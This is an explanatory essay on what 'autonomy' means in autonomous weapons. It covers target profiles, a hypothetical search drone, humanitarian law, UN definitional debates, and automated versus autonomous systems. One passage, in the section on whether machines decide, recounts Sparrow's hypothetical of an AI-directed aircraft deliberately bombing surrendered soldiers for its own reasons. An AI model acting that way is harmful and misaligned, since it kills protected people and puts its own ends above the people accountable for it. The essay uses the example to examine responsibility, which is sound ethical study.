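# What Autonomy Means in Autonomous Weapons

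## What is an autonomous weapon, and how does an attack by one unfold?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense defines the term in nearly these words, as does the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Selecting a target means choosing a particular thing to attack, and engaging it means using force against it. A person activates the weapon by starting its search or making it ready to attack. Landmines fit the definition, as do some guns that warships use against incoming missiles, so autonomous weapons are much older than the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI).

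Suppose a military unit sends an uncrewed aircraft with four missiles to spend two hours searching a 10-by-10-kilometre area for armoured vehicles. When the aircraft's sensors detect something that fits the description of an armoured vehicle, it fires without waiting for anyone to approve the shot. This search drone is hypothetical, but similar weapons exist. Loitering munitions, which are drones with a built-in warhead that circle an area until a target turns up, first appeared in the 1980s. According to *What are LAWS?*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), either an operator on the ground or the munition's own sensors may find the target.

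### From the choice of a target to the strike

An attack by the search drone starts before take-off, when people choose a category of target, armoured vehicles, but not a particular vehicle. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study in international law, describes the widespread working assumption that autonomous weapons in general work this way, finding members of a category that people supply rather than defining their own set of targets.

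No sensor can detect "an armoured vehicle" as such, though. Sensors measure properties such as heat, light, movement, shape and sound. So people have to translate the category into a target profile, a stored description that the weapon compares with what its sensors detect. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, developed the idea in the discussion paper *Target Profiles* (2019), which defines a profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. Some profiles are very crude. A typical anti-personnel mine has a spring that gives way under anything heavier than about 10 kilograms, and that threshold is its whole profile. An anti-vehicle mine may work in the same way with a threshold of 150 kilograms. The search drone would need a more detailed profile, perhaps combining the heat of a large engine with the outline of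 a hull and turret.

People also set the limits of the search, which here are the 100-square-kilometre box and the two hours. If the drone works as intended, it will strike nothing outside the box or after the two hours end. Its four missiles also limit it to four strikes. Someone then activates the drone.

From here on the drone repeats a cycle that doesn't require a person. Its sensors scan the ground, and its software compares each reading with the profile. If nothing matches, the drone flies on. Suppose that after forty minutes the sensors pick up two vehicles on a farm track and both match. The software picks one by a rule its makers wrote, such as choosing the nearer one, and the drone launches a missile. It then resumes searching with three missiles left. In the field's terms, the drone has identified a target (matched something sensed to the profile), selected it and engaged it. Moyes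 calls the whole sequence "sensor-analysis-force" and finds that it underlies every competing account of what an autonomous weapon is. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) gives much the same description, of weapons that select and engage targets based on sensor processing instead of human input.

The person who activates the weapon therefore does not know which object it will strike, or exactly when or where. Before launch, the commander of the search drone could have specified armoured vehicles, a search area and a four o'clock deadline, but could not have known that the drone would strike the nearer of the two vehicles on the farm track at 14:40. The ICRC says this follows from how the weapons work, because sensor readings and a generalised profile trigger each strike, and the user cannot know in advance what the sensors will detect.

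Moyes draws the same distinction between weapons. An artillery crew applies force to a "where and when", because someone has judged that the target is at a certain place at a certain time. Faulty intelligence or a stray shell can make the strike miss its target, but a person has still decided where and when force should fall. The search drone applies force to a "what". Its commander has specified a kind of target, and the traffic in the box over the next two hours will determine where and when it strikes.

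The profile often matches things people did not have in mind, which makes this more troubling. Article 36's paper treats every profile as an approximation of human intent, and Moyes gives an example that could describe the search drone, in which a commander wants to attack armoured vehicles but the weapon responds to the heat of vehicle engines in general. The chance of a mistake then depends on the surroundings, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the box holds five armoured vehicles and fifteen civilian lorries, the crude profile matches all twenty, and the drone is equally likely to come upon any of them first. The chance that the first missile hits an armoured vehicle is 5 in 20, or one in four. If another twenty lorries drive into the box, the chance drops to 5 in 40, or one in eight, even though the drone has not changed. A narrower profile would reduce these mistakes, but the drone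 would more often pass over a real armoured vehicle because the sensor data did not fit closely enough.

### Piloted drones, and weapons without AI

If a pilot were in charge of the same aircraft, it might still fly to the box and sweep the ground with its camera by itself, but the pilot would watch the pictures, see a tank, decide that this tank is the target and give the order to fire. Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* ("Who Decides to Fire?"), an explainer published in November 2026, gives the example of a drone that may fly itself to its destination but is not an autonomous weapon, because its operator picks the target and decides on the shot. The pilot knows which object the missile is meant to hit, and where, before it leaves the aircraft, whereas nobody knows this with the search drone.

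Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on how it is used rather than on its hardware. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement by its delegation to UN talks on these weapons, gives the example of a missile that can recognise enemy tanks. The US military classes the missile as semi-autonomous if an operator identifies a specific tank and fires the missile at it, but as autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area and attack whatever tanks it finds there. The missile's technical characteristics are identical in both cases, but only in the first does a person pick the tank.

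By this test most military drones are not autonomous weapons. According to APR's November 2026 radio report *Killer robots*, people still controlled the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, though very remotely. But as the Turkish outlet Anews points out, public information does not always show how large a part a human played in an individual attack.

An autonomous weapon may use AI, but it doesn't have to. The search drone might well have image-recognition software trained on thousands of pictures of tanks, but it could also be autonomous using a fixed rule about heat and size, with no AI in any ordinary sense. A landmine is the plainest case, since it needs only a pressure plate and a fuse. The ICRC notes that a weapon can also use AI to navigate or carry out surveillance without being autonomous in the relevant sense. The definition also excludes decision-support systems,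 which are software that recommends targets or actions to people but does not itself apply force. Sari draws the boundary at the human layer, because at least one person has to decide before the output of such software leads to any physical effect. That person may do little more than confirm what the software proposes, which is a serious worry about decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons.

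### The rules that any attack has to meet

International humanitarian law is the body of law that governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight. It applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles and artillery, and states have affirmed this repeatedly at the United Nations. Three of its rules matter most here:

- Distinction: those who attack must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
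- Proportionality: they must not launch an attack if they expect the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions in attack: they must take every feasible step to spare civilians, which includes checking that the target really is a military objective.

Human beings carry these duties. The ICRC, which wants a new treaty, and the United States, which has resisted one, agree on this. The American delegation said that "smart" weapons cannot violate the law any more than "dumb" ones can. A pilot looking at a tank can apply all three rules to that tank, with the road and the houses around it in view. The commander of the search drone has no particular tank to apply them to at launch. How far a judgement made then can cover a strike two hours later is one of the hardest legal questions about these weapons.

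### Why states argue over the definition

The main forum for these questions is the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the expert group). It meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons whose effects are excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Earlier protocols to the treaty deal with mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the treaty's member states held informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up the expert group to continue the work. Government delegations negotiate, while the ICRC, academics and campaigning organisations contribute. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one state can block a text that a hundred others support.

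The delegations have argued over the definition from the start because any future rules will cover only the weapons it includes. Many states favour prohibiting some of those weapons and regulating the rest, which *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) calls the "two-tier" approach. A definition limited to weapons that set their own goals would exclude the search drone, whose goal people chose. Widening it to every weapon that fires on a sensor reading would bring in the search drone, but also a great many systems that armed forces have owned for decades. According to Moyes, some states in the talks feared that a wide definition would include weapons they already had, while others feared that a narrow, futuristic one would shield existing technology from criticism.

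Small changes in the definition's wording can therefore matter a lot. One draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) included a clause under which a weapon still counts even if a human operator set the parameters of the target. Without such a clause, a government could argue that its search drone falls outside the definition because its officers chose "armoured vehicles" before launch. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states not to narrow the definition in the draft then before them. It regarded that definition as the foundation for every provision after it.

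For some time, the United States held roughly that the group could do its work without a working definition of autonomous weapons, because humanitarian law applies to the use of any weapon. It also warned against identifying the characteristics of these weapons with a view to banning them. In a later submission, however, it acknowledged that states' views on the outcome had diverged because they did not agree about which weapons were under discussion. That seems right, since two delegations can hardly agree on whether to restrict a class of weapons if one is thinking of landmines and the other of a machine that nobody has built.

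The group adopted its final report for 2024 to 2026 by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report includes a working characterisation of autonomous weapons based on what a system can do. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that the group's chair presented the report to a preparatory meeting for the treaty's review conference. In November the member states gave the group two more years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, and left open whether it would be binding.

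## What does it mean to call a machine autonomous?

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek words for "self" and "law". The Greeks called a city autonomous if it lived under its own laws, and in the eighteenth century the philosopher Immanuel Kant applied the idea to persons. In the moral philosophy that follows him, to be autonomous is to govern oneself, or, as Totschnig puts it in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), to "give oneself the law". Engineers use the word in a much more modest sense, calling a machine autonomous if it does a job without a person directing it at the time. Autonomous weapons are autonomous only in the engineers' sense, and a good deal of confusion about them comes from taking the word in the philosophers' sense.

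### Governing oneself and working unattended

Moral autonomy is a person's capacity to choose their own ends and answer for the choice. The philosopher Robert Sparrow connects the two in the journal article *Killer Robots* (2007). An autonomous agent's actions originate in the agent and reflect its ends, and a fully autonomous agent has in some sense chosen those ends. So someone who acts autonomously is responsible for the action, and nobody else can take on that responsibility for them. The officer who launches the search drone is autonomous in this way because she could have refused the order and can explain why she didn't if a court asks her to.

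*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes a 2013 passage by Heather Roff, who writes on the ethics of war. Roff called machine autonomy fundamentally different from moral autonomy, since a machine needs only to act in the world with nobody and nothing "immediately directing that action". The word "immediately" allows for direction given in advance. People direct the search drone thoroughly before the search, by writing the target profile, drawing the box and setting the two-hour limit, but nobody directs it once the search begins. Whether that programming is itself a kind of human intervention is a separate dispute.

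A person or machine can have either kind of autonomy without the other. An infantryman whose sergeant talks him through every step by radio, including when to shoot, has almost no autonomy in Roff's machine sense, but he is still a moral agent who could refuse to shoot. The search drone works alone for two hours, but it never chose to hunt armoured vehicles and can't reconsider. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019), two philosophers of technology, find that the technical use of "autonomy" is descriptive while the human use is normative. A doctor who learns that a patient is autonomous has a reason to respect the patient's wishes, but an officer who learns that a drone is autonomous has only learned something about how it operates.

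In *Autonomy*, a chapter in a handbook on the ethics of AI, Wheeler reserves the demanding kind of self-government for an imagined superintelligence that generates its own goals. He puts autonomous weapons and self-driving cars in a milder class of machines, to which people hand over significant control in some domain. He suggests that these machines are arguably the more pressing concern because they already exist or soon will.

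The phrase "fully autonomous" is especially easy to misread. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), a position paper, uses it to describe AI that can develop its own objectives. In writing on weapons, it usually describes a machine that operates with no person in a position to intervene, as Boulanin and Verbruggen explain in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. A search drone out of radio contact would be fully autonomous in the weapons sense, though nowhere near able to develop its own objectives. Someone who reads both literatures could easily conclude that armies are about to field weapons with objectives of their own.

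### Autonomous at what, and from whom?

Even in the engineers' sense, "this machine is autonomous" is an incomplete statement. The control engineer Panos Antsaklis argues in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (2020) that a system is autonomous only with respect to certain goals. He compares "autonomous" to "optimal", which means little until someone says what the solution should minimise or maximise.

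Antsaklis's definition has three parts: a system S, a set of goals G, and a set of uncertainties U, which are the things about the system and its surroundings that might interfere with the goals. S is autonomous with respect to G under U if it can achieve every goal in G, despite any of the uncertainties in U, without external intervention. A car's cruise control, for example, has the goal of keeping a steady speed, and its uncertainties include the slope of the road, gusts of wind and the age of the engine. It is autonomous at holding the speed, within limits, but not at steering. Antsaklis includes uncertainties because without them engineers could simply program every move in advance. Uncertainty is also why a car in city traffic, where pedestrians step out and other drivers change lanes without warning, is much harder to automate than an airport train on fixed rails.

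For the search drone, the goal is to strike armoured vehicles in the box, and the uncertainties include the vehicles' location and number and the weather. The piloted version of the same aircraft may fly to the box autonomously, but it doesn't attack anything autonomously. Whether a drone is autonomous therefore depends on the task. For weapons, the tasks that matter most are selecting and engaging targets.

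The weapons definition differs from Antsaklis's in one respect. His requires that the system be able to achieve its goals. With the crude heat profile from earlier, the search drone's first missile was three times as likely to hit a lorry as an armoured vehicle. Antsaklis allows for goals that a system reaches only with some probability, and gives 95 per cent as an example, but a drone that hits the right target one time in four hardly achieves the goal of destroying armoured vehicles. It is still an autonomous weapon, because it selected and engaged the lorry without anyone's intervention. This seems right for a definition meant to support regulation, because rules that left out incompetent weapons would miss some of the weapons that people most want to restrict.

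The University of Queensland's law school describes autonomy as a relationship, which in technology is between the system and its human operator. The search drone is independent of its operator for two hours, but it still depends on the people who built it, fuelled it and told it what to look for.

Writers differ on how much human involvement an autonomous machine can have. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, surveyed the definitions and found that some rule out continuous human involvement, some direct involvement, and some any human input. A drone that flies and searches alone but needs someone to press a button before each shot doesn't have continuous human involvement, but it does need human input. It would be an autonomous weapon under the first kind of definition, but not under the working definition, because it can't engage a target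 until a person acts.

### Changing one thing about the search drone

Much depends on whether a person has to approve a strike. A factory could build two search drones with the same airframe, sensors, missiles and targeting software, but put a lock on the launcher of only one. The lock opens when a person on the ground has looked at a picture of the target and sent a code. The unit that flies the drone can't remove the lock.

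If both drones fly over the farm track at 14:40, each detects the two vehicles, matches them to the profile and selects the nearer one. The unlocked drone then fires, while the locked drone sends a picture and circles until somebody approves the shot. The software has done the same work in both drones, but only the unlocked one is an autonomous weapon.

An engineer could replace the unlocked drone's image recognition with a single rule, such as "if an object is hot and more than five metres long, fire". Boulanin and Verbruggen call this a simple reflex system and give the landmine as their example. Or the engineer could install a more elaborate program that keeps a map of the box and predicts where a vehicle will come out from behind a wood. The two versions would hit different things, and a military lawyer might well approve one and forbid the other, but both are autonomous weapons because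 they fire without waiting for a person. Installing the elaborate program in the locked drone would not make it autonomous, because it would still have to wait for a person before firing.

The classification therefore depends on whether the weapon can attack without human intervention, not on how intelligent it is. Boulanin and Verbruggen similarly separate the relationship between human and machine from the sophistication of the machine's decision-making, and they place the American definition of autonomous weapons under the first. Antsaklis deliberately leaves the means out of his definition. A system with good sensors and clever software may be called "smart" or "intelligent", but its autonomy depends on what it can achieve unaided.

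The comparison can keep people who accept the working definition from treating intelligence as an unstated part of it. It can't show that the definition is right, because it depends on that definition. Someone who thinks, as the British defence ministry once did, that an autonomous system must understand its commander's intent would look at the same drones and conclude that the software was what mattered.

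The comparison also treats independence and sophistication as separate, though they are hard to separate in practice. Few commanders would want to take the lock off a drone whose software they thought was stupid, and Antsaklis says that higher autonomy typically involves higher intelligence. That is probably one reason people so often take AI to be the essence of an autonomous weapon. The comparison also assumes that the operator's approval is a meaningful check. An operator who sends the code every time without looking at the picture has technically intervened, but this provides little reassurance.

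### Having the capacity without using it

The lock in that example was permanent, but on a real drone it might well be a setting, with one mode that requires an operator's approval before firing and another that doesn't. Engineers sometimes use the term "sliding autonomy" for systems that switch between such modes depending on the mission, the surroundings and what law and policy allow.

Such a drone is an autonomous weapon under the definition even while it is in the mode that requires an operator's approval. The definition covers weapons that *can* select and engage targets without further intervention, and this one can do so after a change of setting. According to Lundgren and Wood, the expert group's 2026 report similarly describes weapons "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by the person operating them. A weapon has a capacity even when nobody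 is using that capacity, just as a car that can reach 200 kilometres an hour still has that top speed when it is parked.

Lundgren and Wood defend this reading with the example of an armed autonomous drone on a reconnaissance flight. If the purpose of the flight determined whether the drone was an autonomous weapon, it would stop being one at take-off and become one again in mid-air if its overseers spotted enemy positions and switched it to strike mode. That would be an awkward basis for a law, particularly one about which weapons a state may buy or build.

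Sparrow's article gives a more practical reason to look at what a weapon can do. He sees an obvious tension between developing autonomous weapons for good military reasons and not letting them use their autonomy. If an army wants the weapon because battles now move too fast for people, it will be tempted to change the setting as soon as one does. A promise to leave the drone in the asking mode is therefore some safeguard, but a weaker one than a lock that the unit can't remove.

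The American treatment of the tank-hunting missile is hard to reconcile with this, because the label changes with how an operator uses the missile. Judged by its capacity, the missile would be an autonomous weapon even when an operator fires it at a particular tank. Both approaches are useful, since a government deciding whether to buy the missile needs to know its capabilities, while an investigator needs to know what it did in a particular strike. It is least confusing to call a weapon autonomous because of its capacity, and to ask separately whether a person chose the target in a given attack.

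Lundgren and Wood similarly separate a thing from its use when they discuss a self-driving car. If an insurgent disables the car's crash-avoidance system and sends it into the gates of a military base, they would say that he has used an autonomous car as an autonomous weapon. The vehicle is still classed as a car, and rules about weapons shouldn't extend to other cars of that model.

If a sensor on the search drone burns out, the drone can't select anything, so under a strict reading of "can" it doesn't meet the definition until someone replaces the sensor. Lundgren and Wood consider this a real flaw, because a regulation with that wording would cover only working weapons. They would add the words "if properly functioning", so that whether a weapon meets the definition depends on its design.

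Emphasizing design also keeps "capable" from being read too broadly. The expert group's wording refers to engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood object that this includes many systems built only to hit objects, because debris from a target may fall on an inhabited area and kill someone. Almost any weapon can kill by accident, so a definition that refers to killing needs to specify whether the designers intended the weapon to kill.

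### The thermostat objection

A thermostat turns the heating on and off all winter without anyone directing it. If that is enough to make a machine autonomous, the concept seems too broad to be useful.

Engineers can accept the thermostat as an example of machine autonomy. It is a fixed feedback control system, and Antsaklis says such systems have a low degree of autonomy because they cope with only a narrow range of disturbances. He traces the ambition to build machines that do things by themselves back beyond a water clock of the third century BC. Wheeler uses the Watt governor, a device that controls the speed of a steam engine, to explain what governance means in a machine. Machine autonomy is old and very common, and most of it is harmless.

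The harm a machine can do on its own depends on what it does when nobody is directing it. A thermostat left to itself may at worst give someone a cold house. An anti-personnel mine works in much the same way, with a threshold and a fixed response, but its response may kill whoever crosses the threshold. Calling a weapon "autonomous" means only that no person has to intervene for it to act. That meaning is thin, but this isn't a fault, because the case for concern also depends on the machine being a weapon.

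Lundgren and Wood think the standard definition is too broad for most purposes, since it groups landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home in on radar with anything that AI may make possible. Taken literally, it even covers war dogs and human soldiers, who can also select and engage targets without further input. They would limit it to "machine-based" systems and then add specifications as needed, such as whether the weapon targets people or objects. Sparrow goes further and holds that "fire and forget" weapons, which pursue a target by themselves to some limited extent, raise no ethical questions beyond those of other modern long-range weapons. That doesn't seem to hold for the search drone, because the crew of an ordinary long-range missile has at least picked its target. But the complaint about breadth is fair, because knowing that a weapon is autonomous means knowing that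 it can attack without anyone approving the target, but very little about how dangerous it is.

### Do machines decide anything?

Other critics object that calling machines autonomous overstates what they can do. Lundgren and Wood distinguish "making choices" from "executing processes" and argue that machines have so far only executed processes, so in that sense all machines are merely automatic. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite two researchers, Stensson and Jansson, who argue that machines can't be autonomous by definition, because the concept implies qualities that technology cannot have. On this view, the search drone's targeting of the nearer vehicle was the result of a calculation rather than a decision.

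Accepting all of this doesn't change the classification. Even if we describe the strike as the output of a process, the missile still hits the vehicle at 14:40, and no person picked that vehicle. Roff's account of machine autonomy doesn't require choice, and Lundgren and Wood themselves go on to define autonomous weapons without it.

Whether a machine could ever do more than execute processes is less settled than they suggest. Totschnig argues that a general AI might change its final goal as its understanding of the world develops, which would bring it much closer to giving itself the law. The usual view is that it couldn't do so rationally, since abandoning a goal makes achieving it less likely. But the search drone can't revise its goal, so this dispute doesn't affect its status.

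In public debate, people on all sides say that autonomous weapons "decide". The book chapter *Human–machine autonomies* (2016) opens with a US Defense Department passage describing progress towards "autonomous systems able to make decisions". *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), an essay on the Blog of the APA that favours the weapons, defines the lethal ones as AI systems that can make and act on decisions about killing enemy soldiers. The word is harmless as shorthand, and people use it of chess programs too, but it becomes a problem when someone draws a conclusion about blame from it.

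Sparrow's *Killer Robots* imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not malfunctioned and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine itself, and finds no option satisfactory. Since he holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. The argument relies on moral autonomy, or something close to it, because the aircraft's makers and commanders are less responsible for what it does the more it acts on ends of its own.

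The search drone has no ends of its own. If it burns a lorry full of refugees, investigators can ask why the officer sent a weapon with a crude heat profile over a busy road. Assigning blame might still be hard, because she didn't know the lorry would be there, and Sparrow thinks unpredictability alone is enough to raise difficult questions. But that difficulty comes from how little she knew at launch, not from the drone taking over her responsibility, which it couldn't do. The Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* notes that such systems are not legal or moral agents.

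The word also matters for arguments about human dignity. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow examines the charge that killing people with autonomous weapons fails to respect their humanity. He finds that the strongest form of the charge depends on seeing the robot as the killer. If the weapon is only the means by which the people who gave the order kill, the charge rests on a largely conventional account of what respect requires, though he thinks even that is enough to justify a prohibition. A campaigner who says that machines must not decide who dies therefore relies on a contested claim about machines. She could instead say that no person chose this particular target, which is true of the search drone whatever one thinks about machine minds. The same correction applies to a general who explains a bad strike by saying that the machine decided.

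## How does an autonomous weapon differ from an automated one?

By the working definition, a search drone that follows a fixed rule about heat and size is autonomous, but in 2017 the British armed forces would have called it automated. They reserved "autonomous" for machines with some more advanced capability than following rules, as did several other governments, though they disagreed about what that capability was. Under such a definition, a government that promises never to build autonomous weapons rules out very little if nearly everything it might build counts as automated.

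### The ladder from automatic to autonomous

Engineers often sort machines into three levels. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) uses a version from civilian robotics, in which an automatic machine performs actions that its makers fixed in advance, whatever happens around it, as some factory robots do. An automated machine starts or adjusts its actions in response to its surroundings. An autonomous machine combines feedback from its surroundings with its own analysis of the situation.

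Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, found different definitions in the academic literature, in which automatic machines give simple mechanical responses, automated machines follow more complex rules, and only machines with some ability to teach themselves are autonomous. The two sets of definitions classify even a landmine differently. It is automatic under the academic definitions because it responds mechanically to a footstep, but it would be automated under the ICRC's because it starts its action in response to its surroundings.

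### What would put a machine on the top rung?

*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve official definitions from states and international organisations. Governments that reserve "autonomous" for advanced machines use some combination of four criteria.

One proposed criterion for autonomy is that people can't predict the machine's individual actions. NATO describes an automated system as following set rules to a predictable outcome, and an autonomous one as following a course that may be unpredictable. The ICRC separates two senses of "predictable". A weapon is predictable in the narrow sense if people know the process by which it works, and in the broad sense if they know what will result from using it. An anti-personnel mine is highly predictable in the narrow sense, since it goes off under anything above a certain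 weight, but the soldier who lays it doesn't know who will step on it or when. If unpredictable results were enough to make a weapon autonomous, the mine would qualify, so the criterion can separate simple machines from complex ones only if it refers to the process.

Another criterion is choice among courses of action. Canada's defence department describes autonomous systems as able to "independently compose and select among various courses of action". Even the crude search drone selects, because it picks the nearer of two vehicles. Composing is a stricter requirement, since the machine has to work out the options for itself.

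The British government told the UN talks in 2016 that an autonomous system would understand what its commander meant to do and, perhaps more importantly, why. Suppose the commander of the search drone wants the armoured vehicles destroyed so that they can't cross a certain bridge, and the bridge collapses half an hour into the search. A machine that met the British description might recognise that the strikes no longer had a purpose and call them off, but the search drone would keep firing at armoured vehicles.

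The last criterion is learning in use, which means that the system changes its own behaviour after an army has fielded it. France expected autonomous weapons to have this ability because programmers can't foresee every situation on a battlefield. China listed it in 2018 as a basic characteristic of these weapons, and thought they would develop in ways that exceeded human expectations. A drone doesn't meet this criterion if its makers trained it on thousands of pictures of tanks and then froze the software before deployment. The ICRC notes that most civilian developers stop training a system before they deploy it, because combining the two stages leads to more errors.

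### A drone that reacts and a drone that plans

Robotics engineers distinguish reactive control, which links a sensor reading directly to an action, from deliberative control, in which the software makes a plan before acting. Suppose the armoured vehicles in the box carry air-defence radars, and an army has two versions of the search drone to hunt them, both of which fire without human approval.

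The reactive version flies up and down the box in fixed lanes while a receiver scans for radar pulses. Its software compares the frequency and timing of the pulses with a stored signature. If they match, the drone turns towards the source and fires; otherwise, it continues along its lane. Many air-defence systems work similarly, according to the ICRC, with software that fires when an incoming object is moving within a set range of speeds and along a certain kind of path.

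The deliberative version has the same goal but no lanes. It divides the box into 100 one-kilometre squares and keeps an estimate of the chance that each contains a vehicle. It flies to a promising square, searches it, revises its estimates and chooses where to go next.

Some invented numbers show how the revision works. Suppose one vehicle is left in the box, and the drone estimates a 10 per cent chance that the vehicle is at the edge of a certain wood. Its sensors detect a vehicle 80 per cent of the time when one is there. The drone flies over the wood and detects nothing. Before the flight, there was a 2 per cent chance that the vehicle was there and the sensors would miss it (0.10 × 0.20), and a 90 per cent chance that it was somewhere else. The new estimate for the wood is therefore 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.90), or about 2 per cent. The estimates for all the other squares go up slightly, and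 the drone makes a new plan.

A drone that plans its own route follows predefined rules, as does one that matches radar signals. The planning drone seems more autonomous because nobody at the base can say where it will be in forty minutes. Yet if engineers gave its software the same readings twice, it would produce the same route both times. A machine can make its own plans by following rules, so it is hard to use rule-following to separate automated weapons from autonomous ones.

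### Two attempts to draw the line

Some writers on military ethics think weapons must be sorted into semi-autonomous, automated and autonomous types, because each raises its own ethical problems. The distinction is useful for tracing mistakes. If the radar-matching drone hits the wrong thing, investigators can look for the rule that caused the mistake and the person who wrote it. But if a drone has changed its own rules since leaving the factory, they may find that no person wrote the rule that caused its mistake.

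The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, a doctrine publication from 2017, sets the highest threshold for autonomy. It defines an autonomous system as one that "is capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system uses that understanding, and its perception of its surroundings, to bring about a desired state, and it can choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight. Its overall activity is predictable, though its individual actions may not be. An automated system follows predefined rules in response to its sensors, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output.

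The UK Ministry of Defence warned its staff that manufacturers often described systems as autonomous when the British military would consider them automated. It also wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist and might never exist, and that Britain did not intend to develop them.

The British test captures something important, because a machine that understood the reason for an attack could recognise when that reason no longer applied, as with the bridge. Much of the worry about autonomous weapons is that this kind of judgement will be lost. But as a definition, the test excluded the weapons that lacked it. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the British parliament, objected that the bar might be impossible to meet and that the definition differed from those other states used. Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*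 argued that such a futuristic definition badly undermined Britain's pledge. This is hard to dispute, since Britain could have built thousands of search drones without breaking it.

The ministry has since withdrawn the doctrine. Its 2022 replacement is less strict, according to Lundgren and Wood, though still narrower than the American and ICRC definitions. POST's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing for members of parliament, gives another British definition, from the government's defence laboratory, in which an autonomous system uses AI to determine its own course of action and can respond to situations that nobody programmed in advance. The drone with the fixed heat rule would still not be autonomous under this definition.

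Taddeo and Blanchard set a much lower bar than the British doctrine did, and tried to state it in technical terms. Their definition is long, but it comes apart into six clauses:

- An autonomous weapon system is an artificial agent that can at least change its own internal states to achieve a goal, in a changing environment, without another agent's direct intervention.
- It may also have some ability to change its own transition rules without such intervention.
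- Someone deploys it with the purpose of exerting kinetic force, meaning physical force, against an object or a person.
- To this end it can identify, select or attack the target without another agent's intervention.
- Once deployed, it may operate with or without some form of human control.
- A lethal autonomous weapon system is one whose goal is to exert kinetic force against human beings.

A system's internal state is its configuration at a given moment, which for the planning drone would include its 100 estimates and the number of missiles left. A transition rule, f, determines the next state, f(s, x), from the present state, s, and the sensor readings, x. When the drone cuts its estimate for the wood from 10 per cent to 2, it changes s but not f. If it began to calculate its estimates by a different method because the old one kept failing, it would be changing f, which is learning in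 use.

Taddeo and Blanchard call a device automatic, rather than autonomous, if it changes state only when something outside triggers it. Their example is the landmine, which they exclude from autonomous weapons because it pursues no goal and merely reacts to a footstep. Yet they also say an autonomous weapon could work without any ability to adapt, using a sensor that detects an incoming object and an algorithm that fires at it. That weapon seems as reactive as the mine. They could answer, using an older account of agents that they quote, that a mine receives only a force while the other weapon interprets information. But a naval mine that listens for the sound of a particular kind of ship also interprets information, so some mines would be autonomous weapons by that standard.

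The table applies the definitions to the two drones and to a third, which plans its search and also learns while in use. All three fire without approval.

| Definition | Matches radar signals | Plans its search | Plans and learns in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working definition | autonomous | autonomous | autonomous |
| ICRC's version of the ladder | automated | autonomous | autonomous |
| Firlej and Taeihagh's version | automated | automated | autonomous |
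| UK Ministry of Defence, 2017 | automated | automated | neither, unless it understands intent |
| Taddeo and Blanchard | unclear | autonomous | autonomous |

### Does a blurred line matter?

The ICRC set out a scale of terms but used "autonomous" for both automated and autonomous systems, because it found "no clear technical distinction" between them and no universal agreement on what the words mean. It also noted that the labels change over time. People once thought of aircraft autopilots as intelligent, and now regard them as merely automated. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), a statement by an American think tank, similarly describes the words as marking a spectrum of complexity, on which people can disagree about how complex a machine must be to count as autonomous.

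Taddeo and Blanchard accept that the boundary is blurred in practice but deny that it is subjective, because computer scientists who study artificial agents understand the difference fairly clearly. They have a point, since the radar-matching drone and the learning drone are different machines even if the ones in between are hard to classify.

An unclear boundary between automated and autonomous weapons causes more problems in a treaty, though. A government accused of breaking a ban on autonomous weapons would have an incentive to argue that its drone was highly automated rather than autonomous. An inspector would then have to examine the software and settle a question on which engineers disagree. It isn't always easy to check whether a drone needs someone's approval before it fires, but the inspector would at least know what to look for.

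The United States has a different objection, which it repeated in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. It argues that criteria based on technical sophistication, or on "levels" of autonomy, may become obsolete as the technology advances. In its view, the law is concerned with how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do, so the type of algorithm matters no more than whether a rocket burns solid or liquid fuel. The American military wrote its own definition to describe weapons such as Aegis and Phalanx, naval defence systems it had used for decades.

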